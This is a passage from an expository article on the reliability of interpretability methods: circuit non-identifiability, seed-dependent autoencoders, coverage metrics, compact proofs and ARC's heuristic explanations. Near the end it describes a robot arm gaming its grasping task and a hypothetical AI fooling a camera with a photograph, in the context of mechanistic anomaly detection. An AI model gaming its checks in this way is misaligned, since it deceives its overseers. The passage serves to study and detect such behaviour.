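The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They tried to label each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. For instance, a neuron that adds its two inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as true, the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only 2 as true, it is an AND gate. Each label also has to fit what the next layer does, which eliminates some combinations. Even so, an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit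 remained, or 45,543 altogether.

The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as researchers do with interchange interventions. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth the researchers allowed. They tried only the two described above, and both reached 100% interchange accuracy. Together, these algorithms had 159 perfect maps onto the network's neurons. The maps only had to sort activations into 0s and 1s, so several explanations can pass the same test even without the arbitrarily complicated maps that Sutter and his colleagues used.

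The total of more than 45,000 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network with spare capacity may do the same job twice, like the one with routes P and Q, and then both explanations can be true as long as neither claims to describe the only mechanism. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with a harmless connection added. And running a circuit alone shows that it can do the job, not how much it contributes in the intact network. The basic difficulty remains, because a researcher who found one of these explanations and stopped would have had a perfect score and no sign of the others.

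As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring simpler explanations did not single one out. The researchers also doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

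By contrast, when the researchers trained one network to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. Beyond four, the change was not statistically significant. Language models have vastly more neurons than these toy networks and vastly more to do, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger in them. A somewhat larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

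### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model's behaviour, but researchers can change an irrelevant detail of an analysis and repeat it. For example, a sparse autoencoder starts its training from random numbers, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

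Each autoencoder learned 32,768 features. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this twice, first comparing the weights that detect a feature and then the weights that write it back into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (A similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.) Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

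The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was active on single characters or short fragments inside longer words.

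A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be real. The model may well respond to country abbreviations in court citations even if a second autoencoder doesn't give them a feature of their own. The result is a much bigger problem for some researchers' hope of listing all the features in a model and using the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. A list taken from one dictionary would depend partly on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

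The stability of the features depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a design called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each piece of text. Autoencoders with the older penalty on total feature strength agreed more often, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement with that design and smaller dictionaries. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to training settling on one of many solutions that fall short of the best possible one. The results therefore show that training doesn't reliably find a single best dictionary, but one could still exist.

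### High scores from untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots of apparent brain activity. A scanner measures so many points that some will look active by chance, and a standard statistical correction made the spots disappear. Méloux and other researchers argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has a worse form of this problem. They say that correcting for chance would not be enough for a neural network, because for many common questions even a full record of the computation doesn't determine a unique explanation. They want researchers to treat interpretability claims as statistical inferences about causes.

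A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, to sparse autoencoders trained on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The paper scores the autoencoders' features with a common automated method, in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. The language model then sees passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those words.

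In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The method can produce bad scores, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that a repeated word got different numbers each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found that the scores distinguished the two well.

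An autoencoder trained on a random network can still learn features that have accurate descriptions, because the network receives real text. A word such as "river" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random arithmetic does not necessarily destroy that pattern. The autoencoder can then learn a feature for "river", and the description "active on the word river" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.

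So a high score has at least two explanations: the model learned a concept during training, or the feature reflects a pattern that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues' measure of how many words a feature responds to suggests a real difference between trained models and the random baseline, but the usual average score misses it. They do not claim that features from trained models are meaningless. The test takes little effort to repeat, and a researcher who reports a high score without a random baseline has left out the easiest way to find out how much of it comes from training.

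### Circuits that depend on the prompts

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers usually give each connection an importance score by patching it or estimating the effect of patching it. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample and measures its margin of error.

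They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters on three standard tasks, including the Mary and John sentences. For each task they made 100 new sets of prompts by drawing at random from the original set, so some prompts were repeated and others were missing. They ran the whole search on each set and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

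The average overlap was 0.561. For two circuits of 20 connections each, that means about 14 in common. Rewording the prompts or generating new ones of the same kind changed the circuits less, with overlaps of about 0.8.

Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. Fast estimates of the effect varied more, often by more than the average.

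The search settings could matter even more than the prompts. On a task in which Llama has to continue a sentence with a later year than the one given, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet they were almost equally accurate. Their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. This resembles the XOR network result, except that neither circuit here is perfect.

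Many of the other circuits were too poor to count as rival explanations, and bad estimates can be expected to differ from each other. Circuits from the resampled prompts disagreed with the full model 44% of the time on average, and on the Mary and John task the Llama circuits disagreed with it on roughly 70% of prompts or more. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which means that no amount of data could single out one circuit. Some of the instability they measured might disappear with more prompts or better estimates. Either way, a single circuit from a single set of prompts is weak evidence that its connections, and not others, produce the behaviour.

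### Neurons or learned features

The circuits in that study are made of connections between a model's own components, while many others are made of features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Researchers adopted these features largely because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings, but in 2026 several groups questioned whether the change had been necessary.

One of them was Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 paper that described the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he now argues that he and much of the field misread this evidence. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in that image classifier's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design and to weak tools. He reports that in a network of the same size, trained on the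 same data but with an improved design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a more limited claim about language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Most earlier studies described a neuron by the inputs that activate it, whereas Shone and Dunlap looked at what it contributes to the output. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's running total. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer. This neuron looks like a confusing mixture of computer security and the Bible when described by its inputs, but it has a single, simple effect on the output.

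In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure doesn't rule out a neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact is still spread across neurons, in that researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get it wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

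Two other studies support the return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoder features, so describing a circuit in neurons need not add parts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters had either a single role or one that far outweighed the others. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

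That last figure may not be typical, because the Qwen model sends each piece of text to a few of its many MLP blocks, and the experiment left one always-active block unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has so many more in total. An explanation in terms of neurons can therefore involve a smaller share of a larger model and still be much longer.

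There is older evidence against neurons too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares them with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret. The best unit may also differ between parts of the same network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a transformer to fit extra features into the running total that all its layers share, where space is short, but not into the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, neurons would be good units for the MLP blocks, but researchers would need other units for the running total.

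Neurons have one clear advantage for identifiability because they are part of the network. Two researchers who study the same model start with the same list of neurons, whatever random seeds they use. They may still disagree about what a neuron does, as the "John" neuron shows, and they still have to justify describing the model in terms of neurons.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that several explanations pass the same tests. Physicists don't need to choose between Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's outputs can use either description.

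An engineer who wants to disable part of the network needs to know which description is right. If the first is right and one of the checks always fails, the network outputs 0 for every input and gets half of them wrong. If the second is right, the remaining check still works, and the network gets only one input in four wrong.

We can therefore reasonably accept several explanations that pass the same tests, as long as they all give the same answer to the question at hand. In the harmful-intent study, steering against refuse-and-redirect worked just as well on a subset of the attention heads. This supports the claim that the pattern causes most of the errors, but it doesn't show which heads are responsible. That would matter to a developer who wanted to repair the model without affecting anything else.

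But researchers can only compare the explanations they have found. Méloux and colleagues could list thousands for their tiny network, but people who study language models usually find one and publish it. To show that rival explanations agree, they would first have to look for rivals, for instance by changing the seed, the prompts and the settings of the search. In their later study, Méloux and colleagues suggest that the result could be a distribution of possible circuits instead of a single one.

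How hard to look for other explanations depends on the claim, much as claims on a higher causal rung need stronger evidence. For steering, it may be enough that a direction reliably changes the behaviour, even if many other directions would do the same. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the best unit can vary with the task, as Williams and colleagues expected. A claim that something is absent, such as "this model has no feature for deceiving users", needs a far more thorough search, because a different dictionary might contain a feature the first one missed.

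Researchers could also require explanations to be consistent. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. The average in their own experiments is below that threshold. For autoencoders, researchers could keep only the features that appear with several seeds. These are easier to interpret on average, and Paulo and Belrose cite work in which training two autoencoders together and pushing them to agree improved the results.

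A rule like this could exclude the features needed to find a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the features that were active least often tended to be the ones that no other seed found. The rule would also be too strict if it applied to separate training runs of the model itself. Two networks can learn to do the same task in different ways, and a correct explanation of one would then be false of the other.

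Results can also be consistent because of how they were produced. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, so features that seem to match from one layer to the next may do so partly because of the shared seed. Agreement between repeated runs shows only that a method is stable. A program that always returned the first of the 85 XOR circuits on its list would score a perfect 1.0 for overlap without examining the other 84.

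## How much of the behaviour an explanation covers

Even if researchers found the same circuit in every search, it might account for only a small part of what the network does. They usually estimate an explanation's coverage, or completeness, by replacing part of the network with the explanation's version of that part, then measuring how much worse the network performs.

### What "90% explained" leaves out

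One common measure is the share of loss recovered, as in causal scrubbing. On this scale, the network's normal loss counts as 100%, and its loss without any explanation, for example when it guesses at random, counts as 0%. For sparse autoencoders, researchers also report the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1.

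An activation's variance may have little to do with its effect on the model's output. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, where the first accounts for 95% of the variance and has no effect on the output, and the second accounts for the other 5% and determines whether the model refuses. A reconstruction that keeps only the first number explains 95% of the variance but loses all the information about refusals.

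Loss recovered measures behaviour more directly, but the percentage can make a weak explanation look good. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0, and guessing at random among 60,000 pieces of text gives a loss of 11.0. An explanation that brings the loss to 2.9 recovers 90%. If ten times as much training computation lowers the loss by about 11%, as it roughly has for past language models, getting from 2.9 to 2.0 would take about 1,700 times as much computation. The explanation therefore performs about as well as a model trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, and the missing 10% includes nearly everything that makes the full model impressive.

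Ryan Greenblatt, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, has proposed a stricter standard that counts bits of optimisation. One bit is one halving of the possibilities, so picking one setting out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits. Greenblatt wants researchers to be able to account for 90% of the bits that training put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. The missing bits should also be no more important, on average, than the rest. Roughly, this means that someone could use the explanation to build an AI as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training computation. In the example above, that AI would have a loss of about 2.01, so the explanation would have to recover 99.9% of the loss.

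Choosing the parts at random matters because researchers tend to publish the parts they understood. The curve detectors in an image classifier are among the best-understood parts of any network. Greenblatt estimates that the work on them explained about half of the loss but probably well under 10% of the bits. He also expects a full account of a model with a trillion parameters to take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

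Nobody knows how to count the bits in a particular part of a model, and the conversion to training computation is only approximate. The standard is also much stricter than necessary for many questions. For example, the harmful-intent researchers restored most of Haiku's accuracy while understanding very little of the rest of the model. Greenblatt asks for this much because he sees no obviously easier way for bottom-up research to settle whether a model is secretly deceiving its developers. He thinks higher-level methods have a clearer path to being useful without such complete success.

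### Ten thousand failures

An average also doesn't show which cases the explanation gets wrong. If an explanation of when a model refuses is right on 99.9% of inputs, it is wrong 10,000 times in ten million uses.

Suppose an explanation is right about 99.9% of a model's 10 million uses, and one use in 100,000, or 100 in total, is a request for help with something very dangerous. If the explanation's 10,000 failures are spread evenly, there is a 90% chance that it is right about all 100 dangerous requests. But it could also be wrong about all 100, since they would make up only 1% of its failures. Testing the explanation on 10,000 random uses probably wouldn't reveal this, because there is a 90% chance that the test would include none of the dangerous requests.

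Failures are likely to cluster in unusual cases, because researchers build explanations from inputs they have seen, and a method that minimises average error gains little from capturing a feature that is rarely active. Some users also look for unusual inputs on purpose. The intervention in the harmful-intent study left about nine of the 129 questions with wrong answers. These errors hardly affect the average, but they would matter a great deal if they all came with the most harmful statements.

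Coverage figures are therefore more informative when researchers report them separately for the inputs that matter most and test many more of those inputs than a random sample would contain. This works only for cases that someone has thought of. To cover the others, researchers would need an account of what the network does in every context.

### One prompt or every prompt

Much of the best-known circuit research explains a single prompt or a narrow family of prompts. Researchers have long hoped for a more general description of a network, one they could read like a computer program. The weights are the obvious place to look for it, because they stay the same for every prompt.

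Superposition makes the weights hard to read. Because features overlap in the transformer's running total, a strong connection can appear between unrelated features. Researchers at Anthropic call such connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) measures them in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters.

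Researchers rewrote a language model as a list of direct connections among its input tokens (pieces of text), positions, learned features and possible outputs. In the original model, features share a few channels, but the list gives each connection its own weight, so it contains 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" pushes the model towards predicting "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model reads "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, it still correctly predicts "E", because other paths through the model outweigh that connection.

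To explain this one prediction, we can note that "utions" lost and move on. To describe the model in every context, we have to find out whether that weight ever does anything useful. Turner and colleagues measured a weight's *effectiveness*, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much the loss rises without it:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{without } w} - L_{\text{with } w}\big].$$

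The "utions" weight is harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Large weights were not always misleading, though. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the expected characters and punctuation. Another feature seemed, from its weights, to respond to a token's position, but it actually responded to new lines in computer code. The position reached it by two paths that almost cancelled out.

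Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But this still leaves around 100 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Cutting the number of weights to match the original model seriously harmed performance.

In these results, the explanation also grows quickly as it covers more of the behaviour. Turner and colleagues estimated from a random sample that 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%. The extra nine percentage points make the list of weights more than five times as long. These figures add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could do more harm. The researchers suspect that a better way of ranking the weights would not shorten the list much, but that describing the model in different units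 might.

### Proofs that use an explanation

One way to cover every input is to prove something about all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of a network to shorten proofs about its accuracy. The claim to be proved has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l,\mathcal{M}(t))\big] \ge b,$$

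where $\mathcal{M}(t)$ is the model's output on input $t$, $l$ is the correct answer, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of inputs with their probabilities. The number $b$ is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A *tight* bound is close to the real accuracy, and a *compact* proof takes little computation.

The task, Max-of-K, was to output the largest of K numbers. The researchers mostly used four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds, each with a single attention head, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. They studied one model and found that its head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number just below, then copies what it attends to. Measurements on the other 150 models fitted the same description.

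Without an explanation, the only proof is to run the model on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Take the input (50, 12, 33, 40). If the model is right on every input that keeps 50 as the largest number and 40 in last place, and fills the other places using at most one of 12 and 33, such as (50, 12, 12, 40) and (50, 33, 33, 40), then it must also be right on (50, 12, 33, 40). The proof therefore has to check only inputs with up to three different numbers. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so the researchers call it the cubic proof. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, including the finding that the attention a number receives depends mostly on its size and very little on which number comes last.

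| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Shorter than cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, using less of the explanation | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The researchers compared 102 strategies: the exhaustive check, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

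Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting its *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. The exhaustive check leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each possible input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that the explanation fitted better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any causal-mechanistic explanation, because accurate explanations score better on the bound and simple ones score better on the length of the proof.

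A proof has to assume that the parts an explanation leaves out take whatever values would hurt the model's performance most, whereas ordinary ablation replaces them with an average or a random sample. The worst-case assumption gives a guarantee, but it makes small errors add up quickly. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 point, and 100 components each add an unexplained error of 0.03 points in one direction or the other. In the worst case, all the errors count against the right answer and total 3 points, so the proof fails. If their directions are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.3 points, and it overturns the answer about once in 2,300 cases.

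This happened even in the tiny Max-of-K models. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors were small, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but a compact proof is meant to save that kind of work. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in a real network.

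The method has other limits. The models had one layer and no MLP blocks, and the researchers learned nothing important from the proofs. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" and very hard to write for "don't deceive the user". The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy, so the cubic proof's 95.31% allows for errors on as many as 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

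Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, goes further in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run, because a proof must account for every possible interaction between parts, even those irrelevant to the behaviour. ARC still sees the proofs as a useful step towards something less strict.

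### Assuming that things are unrelated

Mathematicians often believe statements that they can't prove. They expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, for instance, because nobody has found a reason for any digit to be more common than the others. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want to turn this kind of reasoning into a precise method. Its main ingredient is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection:

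$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] \quad \text{by default}.$$

A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. ARC calls such an argument a heuristic explanation. Further arguments can overturn a heuristic explanation, but not a proof.

We can try this on twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of $n$ and $n+2$ were unrelated, both would be prime for about one $n$ in 191. But if $n$ is an odd prime, $n+2$ is also odd, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. And since $n$ isn't a multiple of 3, $n+2$ has a one in two chance of being a multiple of 3, instead of the usual one in three. This lowers the estimate to one in 127. Correcting for the other small primes in the same way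 gives about one in 145, which is close to the true frequency.

The argument about odd numbers is correct, but by itself it makes the estimate worse. Someone who wanted a high estimate could present only that argument. Christiano and colleagues describe their main open problem similarly, as finding an estimator that accepts the intuitively good arguments of this kind but not spurious ones.

Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they trace a circuit from one curve detector to another, they assume that no hidden component cancels the signal, although they haven't checked every neuron. A proof would have to rule out such a component, while a heuristic explanation can assume there is none until someone finds one. ARC also published a draft in which Gabriel Wu applied the approach to a Max-of-K model. By estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst, Wu got a figure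 much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

### Counting surprise

ARC has proposed a way to score heuristic explanations, called *surprise accounting*. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. The score adds two quantities:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

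Every pattern an explanation relies on that could easily have been different counts against it, and so does whatever remains surprising once we know those patterns.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss that comes up heads, which is one bit of surprise, or 256 bits in total.

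| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE if either of its inputs is TRUE, which happens three quarters of the time for random inputs. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and leaves $256 \times \log_2(1/0.75)$ bits.

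The pattern of NOT gates involves 15 pairs of connections. Where the inputs enter the circuit, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other lacks one. In all later layers, the halves match. This pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree and raises the chance of TRUE to 78.1%, but describing it takes 15 bits, so the total barely changes.

Once we also notice that the seven pairs of AND and OR gates are swapped, we can see that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. One half must therefore output TRUE, so nothing surprising is left to explain. ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its exact opposite, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

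The pattern of NOT gates was essential to the final explanation, but it improved the score by less than a tenth of a bit when it was added. An explanation with a low score can therefore be part of a very good one. Percentages of loss recovered could mislead in the same way.

ARC also uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. Under the definition in ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), researchers fully understand a model's performance when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. This definition uses the same unit as Greenblatt's standard but requires all of the bits rather than 90% of them.

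The tiny networks in *AlgZoo* show how demanding the definition is. One network with ten parameters receives two numbers and has to identify the smaller. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. To explain this performance, ARC checks the signs and sizes of certain parameters (14 bits), then compares pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input (4 bits). In two other regions, ARC confirms that a pair of coefficients is equal to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits). The total is 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation needed to produce the network. ARC believes it also more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters.

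Researchers tried to derive the accuracy of a 432-parameter network from its weights, but couldn't. The network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute. Three of these, for example, keep track of the largest number so far, each leaving out a different recent input. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the original network's remaining neurons had too many connections to untangle, and the errors in the researchers' approximations grew as they went.

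### Estimating without samples

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical target, described in *Competing with sampling*. The easiest way to estimate how often a model does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. ARC wants a *mechanistic* estimate, derived from the network's structure, that is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Such an estimate doesn't depend on assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. If a network answers 1 on 100 inputs and we don't know why, we have learned only about those 100 inputs.

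The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible. For a network with parameters $\theta$ there should be an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$, and an estimator $G$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

using about as much computation as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would make with that many runs. The variable $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer. An explanation that helps with many random questions has to contain something about how the network works.

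The main attraction of explaining a network's structure is that it can help us estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds once in a million uses. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities and get $10^{-18}$. Estimating each condition separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about $10^{18}$. But the estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the same unusual input triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

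ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reports the first clear success on neural networks. The researchers estimated the average output of networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons by tracking how a probability distribution changes from layer to layer, without running the networks. Their best methods beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes using less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. In some cases they also estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect, with errors below 30%.

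These networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC explains that training can create the kinds of complicated dependence that the method leaves out, so the method doesn't yet work on trained networks. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The next step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

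The explanations ARC has in mind may be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, since only the estimator has to use them. ARC therefore avoids some of the difficulties of making networks understandable, but it also loses one of the usual ways of noticing that an explanation is wrong, which is having a person read it.

Critics have questioned whether the idea of explaining everything makes sense. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, recalls that outsiders would quickly ask what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and that he couldn't answer. Comparing an explanation's estimate with one from sampling partly answers them, because anyone can check which is more accurate. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, as Mike Winer of ARC acknowledged in a personal account of its research in June 2026. He added that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single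 non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

Some of a model's behaviour also has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights only record the result. If we accept this as a brute fact, it's unclear why we shouldn't also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as one. Winer answers that researchers can learn facts about the data by sampling, because nobody has optimised the world to look safe to them. But training has optimised the model to look good, so its behaviour needs a mechanistic explanation. This distinction between data and model is sensible, though ARC has spent little time on the details.

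A model could also contain structure that nobody finds. Cryptographers generally believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code would reveal no more than running it. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording structure as it forms. If some structure goes unrecorded, the estimator will treat the parts involved as unrelated and may greatly underestimate the probability of a rare catastrophe.

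### Good outputs for unusual reasons

ARC originally wanted explanations to catch outputs that look good for the wrong reason. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives the example of a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would check whether a behaviour has its usual cause. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and a camera shows that the diamond is still there. Ordinarily, the explanation is that the diamond has stayed in place. If the AI puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the picture looks the same, but that explanation no longer accounts for it. The detector would raise an alarm even if nobody had thought of photographs in advance.

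ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three problems: defining an explanation formally, finding explanations that are specific enough, and checking whether a particular output happened for the reasons a given explanation describes. ARC thought the second problem was the biggest risk. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds that causal scrubbing might supply a suitable definition if heuristic arguments don't.

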